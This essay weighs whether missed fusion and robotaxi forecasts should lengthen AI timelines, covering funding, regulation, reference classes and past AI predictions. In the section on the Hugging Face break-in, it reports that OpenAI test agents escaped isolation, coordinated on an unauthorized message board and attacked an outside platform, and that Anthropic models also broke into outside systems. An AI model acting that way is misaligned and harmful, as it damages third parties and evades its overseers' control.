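AI spending is on a much larger scale. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, equipment, energy and leases. The total includes some unrelated items, and some of the leases run for up to 30 years, so the companies will not spend it all soon. Fortune reported that the first four companies planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025.

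The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses bring in less cash than they spend on running costs and investment. A company can cover that gap from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares, but it then depends on lenders and shareholders more than it did when profits paid for everything.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Yet two weeks after the November fall, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Falling share prices had made it more expensive for some companies to raise money,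 but a large offering was still possible.

AI companies also have products that people already buy, including subscriptions, programming tools and access to their models. Nobody has ever sold a kilowatt-hour of fusion electricity, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses more than five dollars for every dollar it takes in. Because a company with sales can keep its researchers after investors lose interest, AI is less likely to suffer a collapse like the one in US fusion budgets, which left no source of money for the next machine.

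However, revenue is better at sustaining current spending than at sustaining growth in spending. Customers who pay for today's models may not pay for a training run several times larger, and Fortune carried a report in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating. Forecasts that extend AI's recent progress assume that computing power will keep growing, and even a pause in spending growth would slow the increase in computing power.

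Suppose a company has doubled its chip purchases every year and has just bought 4 units, so it owns about 8 in total (4 + 2 + 1 and so on). If purchases keep doubling, it will own 32 after two years, which is two doublings. If it buys 4 units a year instead, it will own 16, which is one doubling. Freezing the budget therefore halves the number of doublings in computing power over the first two years, and growth slows further after that. Better chips would soften the effect, and scrapping old ones would make it worse.

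A loss of funding delayed fusion but had little effect on the leading driverless-car company. AI has not yet had such a loss, but it clearly depends on rising investment. A loss of funding would affect both kinds of milestone, because companies need chips to train new models and to run them for customers.

### What a slowdown would add to a forecast

A forecaster can estimate the delay from two numbers, the share of AI progress that comes from growth in computing power and the fraction by which that growth falls:

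new wait = old wait ÷ (1 − share × fall in growth)

If computing growth drives half of progress and better methods drive the other half, halving computing growth slows progress to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75% of its old pace. A five-year wait then becomes 5 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7 years, which is a slip ratio of 1.33.

This assumes that the slowdown starts today and lasts until the milestone, that the two sources of progress add together, and that research into better methods is unaffected. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

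| Scenario | Wait |
|---|---|
| Computing growth continues | 5 years |
| It halves for two years, then recovers | 5.5 years |
| It halves, but only from two years' time | 6 years |
| It halves today and stays there | 6.7 years |
| It halves, and better methods also arrive 25% more slowly | 8 years |
| Computing power stops growing altogether | 10 years |

The third row may have the most realistic timing for a retreat that began now, since companies would probably finish many of the data centers already under construction. The share of progress driven by computing growth matters about as much as the timing. Halving that growth would stretch five years to 5.7 if the share were only a quarter, and to 8 if it were three-quarters.

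Even in the last row, the wait only doubles, a much smaller delay than fusion's. AI companies could keep improving their methods on the chips they had already bought, whereas fusion researchers had to wait decades for a larger machine. If investors returned, the companies could start larger training runs as soon as new chips arrived.

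## Regulation

Funding was not the only outside limit on these technologies. Governments also decide when people may use a new machine, and companies often blame them when a date slips. General Motors cited regulatory uncertainty in 2024 when it dropped the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel. But counting such complaints doesn't tell us how much time the rules cost, because a rule holds up a product only if the product is otherwise ready:

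delay from a rule = date of permission − date the product was ready (or zero, if permission came first)

### Federal rules for vehicles

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicle parts such as brakes, airbags and steering columns, while states license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance rules. By June 2025, 34 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. These laws differ on whether a company needs a permit or a backup driver.

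Many federal standards assume that a person will drive. Most level 4 cars meet them by keeping a steering wheel and pedals that nobody uses. A manufacturer that wants to remove the controls can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By July 2025 the agency had granted one, to Nuro, for a delivery vehicle that carries no passengers.

Ford's 2016 promise of high-volume taxis without steering wheels or pedals therefore depended on a change in the law. But Ford could have kept the controls, as Waymo did, and it gave up on the project because profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. Even if Waymo's cars had no controls, the cap would have allowed its whole fleet of about 4,000 in two years, although a fleet of a million would take 400 years.

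The rules have constrained Zoox more, because its vehicles have no manual controls. Its first exemption covered only demonstrations, and Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas for 11 months before it began charging.

Congress has been trying to raise the cap since 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* recounts that in that year the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act and a Senate committee approved the AV START Act, but neither became law. The Senate bill would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year.

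A new SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards, override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft.

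By mid-June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The vote in that title was held by another House committee, not the full House. That committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill containing the first federal rules for driverless trucks. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

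NHTSA can change its own standards without Congress, but it works slowly, and finished only one of the seven automated-vehicle rules it took up between 2018 and mid-2025. In July 2026 its head said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

### California's permits

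A company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It then needs the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve its passenger safety plan.

General Motors had promised that driverless taxis would be running in dense cities in 2019. Cruise did not drive in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel until late 2020, so for the first year of the delay it had nothing to license. It applied to charge passengers in November 2021 and got permission in June 2022. The commission's review therefore explains at most seven months of a delay of about two and a half years.

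Waymo has since asked the commission for three expansions. The dates in the table come from the decision letters, CPUC (2024), CPUC (2025) and CPUC (2026).

| Expansion | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 days |
| San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 days |
| 18 counties, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 days |

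The 2026 review took about four times as long as the earlier ones, although nobody protested against the application. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell (2026), *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*), and Waymo had said then that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo was ready to launch there a week after the commission's approval (Aere (2026), *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*), and it opened at the start of September. The review therefore seems to have delayed the San Diego launch by about two months. An eight-week review, like San José's, would have ended in March and caused no delay.

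The same approval covered Sacramento, where Waymo was still validating its technology in August and had not opened its service by early December. Waymo received permission there before it finished validating, so the review has not delayed the service.

If a rule slows testing, it also postpones the day when the product is ready, and the formula misses that delay. Sacramento illustrates this too, because Waymo's test cars there had to carry a human driver before the approval, according to the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. The institute, a think tank that favors limited government, still called the 2026 review fairly quick for a state agency. States with few rules provide a better check of the formula.

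### Arizona and Texas

Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015, and in 2018 he allowed driverless cars if the company certified that the cars followed the law. A 2017 Texas law let driverless cars use public roads without a special permit. If regulation had been the main cause of delay, both states should have had driverless taxis years before California.

Public driverless rides began in Phoenix in October 2020, about 16 months before Cruise started carrying the public in San Francisco. Some of that gap must be due to San Francisco's denser streets, so 16 months is a rough upper limit on how long California's rules delayed the first service. Cruise gave Texas its first public driverless rides in Austin in December 2022, more than five years after the Texas law and ten months after San Francisco's first rides. Waymo also opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles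 before it opened in Austin.

Companies choose cities for their customers and engineers as well as their laws, and Waymo and Cruise were both based in California. But a company held back only by the law would probably have gone to Texas first. Sergey Brin's 2017 date for public driverless rides also passed with no such rides in Arizona, where the rules were about as light as anywhere in the country.

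The law may matter more in Illinois. Waymo was mapping Chicago in November 2026 while a state bill on driverless cars was stalled (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Lawmakers were considering a pilot program, and rideshare drivers were worried about their jobs. Waymo is still developing its ability to drive in heavier snow, so the law may not yet be what keeps it out of Chicago. If Illinois has still not acted when the cars can handle a Chicago winter, the law will be the main cause of delay there.

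Even under light rules, a state could stop a company's tests after a serious accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later.

### The Cruise accident

In the San Francisco accident of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian because its software had misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the curb.

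Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had relied on the video to show what had happened, that a poor internet connection had interrupted it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

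On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. The company had already lost goodwill. Hiltzik's *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* lists traffic jams and interference with emergency crews among the authorities' concerns about robotaxis that year. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where no government had ordered it to. Its chief executive resigned in November.

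On 1 March 2024, five months after the accident, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles despite protests, so California had not turned against driverless cars in general. The suspension badly hurt the suspended company but had no obvious effect on the schedule of Waymo, the leader.

### Fusion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered licensing fusion plants much as it licenses fission reactors, regulating them under its rules for radioactive materials, or combining the two. In April 2023 the commissioners unanimously chose the rules for radioactive materials, which fusion developers had lobbied for, according to Power Magazine. Those rules already cover radioactive material made in particle accelerators. The lighter treatment makes sense because a fusion plant has no chain reaction that could run away, and its plasma cools within seconds if something fails. The main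 hazards are tritium and the parts of the machine that neutrons make radioactive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, in February 2026. Public comments closed in late May, and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, does not expect the final version until 2027. In *The Fusion Framework*, the Breakthrough Institute supports the NRC's approach and expects states to do most of the licensing.

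Regulation can't explain the missed fusion dates. Nobody has yet built a fusion machine that produces net electricity, so no company has had a working power plant waiting for a license. Unclear rules might still have scared off investors, but Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised more than $1.8 billion in late 2021, 16 months before the NRC decided how to regulate fusion.

ITER is a partial exception. France licenses it as a nuclear installation, and in early 2022 the French regulator barred workers from starting to weld the reactor vessel together until ITER answered questions about radiation shielding and the vessel's parts. Around the same time, engineers found misshapen vessel sections and cracked cooling pipes. Repairing them would have stopped assembly anyway, so it is hard to say how much time the regulator's order added.

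Regulation could start to matter for Helion, which has promised Microsoft electricity by 2028. If its machine works on schedule, Helion will need permission for a commercial plant within about a year of the final rule.

### AI that needs permission

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will face similar limits. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, product development and adoption, and argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators enforce some of these limits. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act has strict requirements for high-risk uses.

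One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after a doctor had spotted the problem. In their view, a slow approval process gives people time to find such errors, and would still be needed if AI methods improved faster.

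Utah's pilot of AI prescribing suggests how long that process might take. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then for the next 400 review decisions after they are made, and then check a weekly sample.

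In the rule used for driverless cars, n successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 3 ÷ n. By that rule, 100 patients without an error would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6%. Those limits may be low enough for acne creams, but not for drugs where one error in a thousand could kill. The stages depend on the number of patients rather than on time, so a service with 50 new patients a day would pass its 500th in ten days. Approval could still be slow if each state and each group of drugs needed its own pilot, just as each state now makes its own decisions about driverless cars.

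Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals and courts, but AI that a company uses internally usually needs no permit. Waymo needs permission because its cars share the road with people who never agreed to the risk, while a software company can start using AI for its programming immediately. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic came largely from AI helping with the company's own research, which no regulator had to approve. The work most likely to accelerate AI is therefore also among the least regulated.

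### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI can also harm outsiders while a company is only testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The break-in might become AI's version of the Cruise accident, but governments have had much less power to respond quickly. Cruise needed a permit to run driverless cars in California, so the DMV was able to stop them 22 days after the accident. OpenAI needed no permit for its test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building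 AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit can take years, and OpenAI can keep developing models in the meantime unless a court orders it to stop.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026 into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also broke into outside systems during tests. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could keep a finished model off the European market but could not stop the tests.

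The Cruise case also suggests that punishing one company need not delay the whole field. Waymo kept expanding while Cruise was suspended. If a court or regulator stopped OpenAI's work, Anthropic and Google could continue, and the first AGI would be delayed only by the length of OpenAI's lead, if it had one. A rule that stopped every leading developer at once would cause a much longer delay.

### Capability and deployment

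Current rules should add almost no time to a forecast of a capability milestone, such as an AI that can do a top researcher's job, because companies can develop and use such a system internally without permission. Governments could change that by requiring licenses for large training runs or internal use. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a two-year halt for every leading developer should add 0.2 years to her mean date, but her median would hardly change.

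How long regulation delays deployment depends on the use. A company can start using AI to write software or draft documents as soon as it is good enough. Where a regulator has to approve AI, as in driving and prescribing, the reviews in California and Utah suggest approval takes months once a product works, and longer in places where no law allows it yet. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much longer delays in the most dangerous uses, and two early examples are too few to prove them wrong.

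AI could be transformative even if regulation kept it out of some industries. Suppose rules keep AI out of a third of all work and AI makes the rest ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the economy would produce 1 ÷ (1/3 + 0.067), or about 2.5 times, as much per hour of work. British output per person grew by less than that in the first century of the Industrial Revolution. The calculation assumes that people would still want the same mix of goods and services, and that displaced workers could move into the regulated third, which might require years of training and new licenses.

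## Whether fusion and cars are fair comparisons

A forecaster who wants to learn from older technologies has to decide which ones AI resembles. Like fusion, AI needs huge sums for each new attempt. Like driverless cars, it learns from data and fails in unusual situations. Like solar panels, AI hardware is mass-produced in growing numbers. Each comparison suggests a different slip ratio. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different track records, and the event itself doesn't determine which class to use.

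Another problem with fusion and cars is that people chose them as examples after seeing the result. Both come to mind easily because their forecasts were wrong, while nobody cites technologies that arrived on time as warnings. This selection effect guarantees that the examples look late. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that writers who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list failures.

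### Studies that sampled forecasts more evenly

The remedy is to choose forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) uses 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A technology counted if anyone in the world had qualified a working system in tests, sold one, or used one, even as an experiment.

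The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Albright that found the same pattern. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trend that computers were already on in 1967.

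The 0.76 is high partly because the test was lenient. It used a capability milestone, so a system could pass even if no army had bought it, and it made no difference whether the system came in 2019 or 1999. The judges and both researchers also worked for the US Army, whose research planning depends on forecasts like these. The gap between information and physical technologies is more useful than the 0.76 because the same judges scored both. It suggests that fusion is a poor guide to AI and cars, which need both software and hardware, are a better one.

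*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used a harder test. Muehlhauser's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study and chose the documents, which included the 1972 book *Limits to Growth* and a 1964 RAND study. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from them, all for ten or more years ahead, and could check 435. A forecast passed if the event came within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted date, a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

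Only 152 of the forecasts passed, or 35%. Technology forecasts passed about as often as the rest, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. The forecasting method mattered more than the subject. Forecasts that extended a measured trend passed 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert judgment.

The Mullins study can't support its further conclusion that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If true, that would be a reason not to add years to every forecast. The team could measure the error only when the event had happened, which left out 187 of the 435 forecasts. Some of those described the state of the world in a given year, so a later date would mean little. The others predicted events that hadn't yet happened, and leaving them out hides the longest delays. The study also excluded 12 events that missed their dates by more than 23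 years.

Judging forecasts only by the events that happened can be misleading. Those events came about six years earlier on average than the experts had expected, which makes the experts look too cautious, but the average covers only 19 of their 61 forecasts. Some of the forecasts may not have been real predictions, since the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942.

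Mullins's test can also be applied to fusion and cars. Their two tables contain 19 predictions that named a date for an event and can now be settled, leaving out Brooks's "not before" dates. Four of them pass:

- Hillis's bet on net fusion energy
- the high-field magnets
- Google's date for commercial service
- Urmson's small deployments

Four of the 19 fusion and car forecasts passed, or 21%, compared with 37% for technology in general. If fusion and cars were no worse than other technologies, there would still be about an 11% chance of four or fewer passing. The comparison is rough, because most of the car forecasts looked only a few years ahead and several came from Musk. But it suggests that fusion and cars are less unusual than their reputation implies, because long-range technology forecasts usually miss.

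Well-known futurists don't have a better record. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several of them, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, and thought Kaku relied on vague hopes for computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum". *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count of predictions, gives a more favorable view. It argues that futurists were often right about what would become possible but expected it too early, while educated opinion badly underestimated what would become possible. If the same is true of AI, it will probably transform the economy despite skeptics' doubts, but later than enthusiasts predict.

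### Forecasts of AI itself

Past forecasts of AI are the most direct reference class. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the theory that AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed clustered similarly.

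Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. People still repeat this finding, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether an expert had made a prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Brooks and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error.

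Armstrong then redid the chart with better groups. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. This may be another selection effect, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

Recent AI forecasts don't fit the joke that fusion is always 20 years away. On Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from 33 years in January 2022 to 8 years in June 2025, a drop of 25 years in about three and a half years.

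### A technology that came early

The choice of example matters, because solar power grew faster than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that in 2016, a slip ratio of 0.33. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall in the 2010s. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of about 80% instead of 23%.

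Solar panels are small and factories make them by the million, so manufacturers could learn from each batch, as AI companies learn from each model. But solar is as hand-picked an example as fusion. It is also a poor guide to AGI because solar cells had worked since the 1950s, and the only questions were how cheap and how common they would become. Nobody has yet built an AGI, so a forecaster also has to allow for unsolved problems. Solar is a better guide to how quickly a working AI system might spread.

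### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks's 2019 argument that AGI can't arrive before driverless cars avoids the reference-class problem because it treats driving as part of AGI, rather than as something similar to it. Its premises are that an AGI could drive anywhere a person can and that cars able to do this are 30 to 50 years away.

Brooks called driving "a very low bound" on AGI, meaning that most of what people can do is harder. He was arguing against forecasts such as those in a 2018 conference survey, where 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years. If he was right, it could not arrive before about 2049, and those respondents were all wrong.

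The first premise implies that AGI by any given date can't be more likely than level 5 driving by that date. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and level 5 a 10% chance has contradicted herself, but she can fix this by lowering her estimate for AGI or raising her estimate for level 5. Brooks lowered his estimate for AGI because he trusted Urmson's estimate for cars. As quoted, Urmson's estimate didn't account for the possibility that AGI would arrive sooner and learn to drive. The argument therefore shows that the two forecasts must be consistent, but not which one is wrong when they aren't.

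Seven years later, the second premise still looks possible for level 5, but it looks much weaker for anything less. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its cars had covered more than 200 million miles by August with nobody driving. Brooks also wrote in 2019 that even Urmson was too optimistic, and that cars would drive themselves within that time only where cities had changed their roads. Waymo's cars drive on ordinary streets, but only in areas the company has approved.

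### Moravec's paradox

The first premise assumes that driving is easier for a machine than most intellectual work because it is easier for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that the opposite is often true. Computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning feels hard, on his account, because it evolved recently and we are bad at it.

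The results of 2026 fit the paradox. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, unproven since 1859, while no robot on sale could be left alone to cook and clean in an unfamiliar home. Leading models also made most of their mistakes on Humanity's First Exam by misreading pictures. A system may therefore do most of a scientist's desk work before it can drive across an unfamiliar city in the snow.

Despite the paradox, driving is a fair test for short forecasts if AGI has to include physical work, as it does in the survey question about machines that can do every task. Brooks's first premise is true in that case. It is false for definitions limited to cognitive work, and for transformative AI that has its effect through research.

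### The robotaxi version

Bouchard (2023) made a milder argument in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* Bouchard argued that driving is a narrow skill that should need much less than AGI, so if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, level 5 cars should have arrived early on the way there. Their absence in 2023 was therefore evidence against AGI by those dates.

How strong that evidence is depends on one number, the chance that level 5 would still have been missing in 2023 if AGI were on course for 2035. Suppose it is 70%, and that the chance is 95% if AGI is further off. Someone who began with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 should then lower it to 24%:

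(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.24

Her estimate would fall to 10% only if she thought level 5 self-driving had about a 75% chance of arriving by 2023 in a world on course for AGI.

The usual reply is that 12 years is a long time in AI. Neural networks were a minor branch of the field in 2011, 12 years before Bouchard wrote. Another is that a car has to carry its computer and react in a fraction of a second, whereas a model working on a proof can use a data center for days. Driverless taxis were slow to arrive even in Arizona and Texas, where the rules were light, which weakens the claim some make that regulation caused the delay.

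In 2026 people in 15 US cities can hail a robotaxi, so the argument that driverless cars are late now has to be about scale and level 5. Waymo's 4,000 cars are about one in 70,000 of the vehicles registered in the United States. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* relies on Andrej Karpathy, who said that his years at Tesla left him "very unimpressed by demos" and influenced his timelines for AI. His warning about demos is sound for products that must work unattended. Each year without level 5 strengthens it as an argument against near AGI only if AGI must be able to drive.

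### AI forecasts that were too late

AI forecasts have missed in both directions, and the slip ratios range from about 0.1 to nearly 4.

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Beat the champion in 1997 | 3.9 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Not yet | over 3 |
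| 2021 | Paid forecasters | 52% on the MATH benchmark | June 2025 | 50% in June 2022 | about 0.2 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI solves a long-standing problem in mathematics | About 2050 | 2026 | about 0.1 |

MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict future scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, nearly the score the forecasters had expected for June 2025.

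In late 2021 Paul Christiano, who lost the robotaxi bets, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, a modest margin because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and in 2025 both systems failed the sixth and last problem.

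Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind, steady work whose length people can estimate, from insight, whose timing nobody can predict. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis. A crude rule for problems of unknown difficulty is that one open for A years has about a t ÷ (A + t) chance of being solved in the next t years. The hypothesis was 153 years old in 2012, so the rule gave it a chance of about 8% (14 ÷ 167) of being solved by 2026.

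Refusing to give a date was right, but the distinction between insight and routine work now looks less sharp. Where a program can check the answers, an AI can try many ideas and discard the failures, so part of the search for an insight becomes routine work.

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists also go wrong by picking a single path to a technology, finding a step on it that looks unlikely, and concluding that the technology will fail, even though another path could succeed. In AI, a forecaster who watched only pretraining would have missed the gains from reinforcement learning.

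### AI forecasts that were too early

Early AI researchers made forecasting errors as large as any in fusion. Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1968. They had seen programs play chess and prove simple theorems, and thought the rest would follow soon, much as Karpathy did after his perfect ride.

The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers that August. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the events were on schedule, but the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. That is a slip ratio of about 1.5, which would move the programming milestone to around March 2028. The group was grading its own predictions, but against numbers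 it had published in advance. The grading also didn't settle the dates, since by November 2026 the group again expected AI to match the best researchers in 2027.

Executives have made shorter-term forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, AI was writing that much of the code for some teams at Anthropic, but not across the software industry.

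OpenAI's nearest date has also passed. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet them. The announcement included no test, so whether OpenAI met the first goal depends on what counts as an intern. If an intern is a system that does useful research chores under supervision, OpenAI probably met the goal, because its public models could already do some of that work. If it is a system that can take on a small project and return sound results, the public models fell short. In Epoch AI's October tests, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted from an employee, though supervisors also send back much of human interns' work. OpenAI may have better systems that it has not released.

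Whether AI forecasts were too late or too early depends roughly on the type of work. The milestones AI reached earlier than forecast were in contests and mathematics, where a problem is fully stated and the answer is right or wrong. Many forecasts that AI would replace people at a whole job set dates that were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still train them, partly because reading scans is only some of what a radiologist does.

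### Which tasks resemble driving

Driving was slow to automate because it combines several difficulties, some of which other work shares. A driver has to interpret what she sees, act within seconds and get rare cases right, and she can't undo a mistake.

| Task | Can stop to think or retry | Needs seeing or moving | Rare errors do serious harm | Like driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | No | No | No |
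| Writing code that others review | Yes | No | Seldom | Slightly |
| Choosing research projects | Yes | No | Seldom, but errors surface late | Slightly |
| Changing a bank's live software | Sometimes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reading medical scans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Nursing or repairing a roof | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the work in AI research is in the upper half of the table. Driverless cars are therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate that work, although choosing projects is harder than driving in one respect, since a researcher may need a year to discover a mistake that a driver would notice at once. Cars are much better evidence about robots in homes, hospitals and building sites. A forecast of transformative AI should give more weight to the record of driverless cars if it depends on those robots than if it depends on faster research.

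## How much to lengthen a forecast: a worked example

The missed fusion and driverless-car dates justify adding more years to some AI forecasts than to others. As of late 2026, forecasters disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are predicting different events.

### Forecasts in late 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which makes his claim hard to test.

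In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the regular gains that come from more computing power, last another year or two (Amodei, 2026). That would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In January 2025 he had expected AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). If he meant the same event both times, his window moved back about five months in 17 months.

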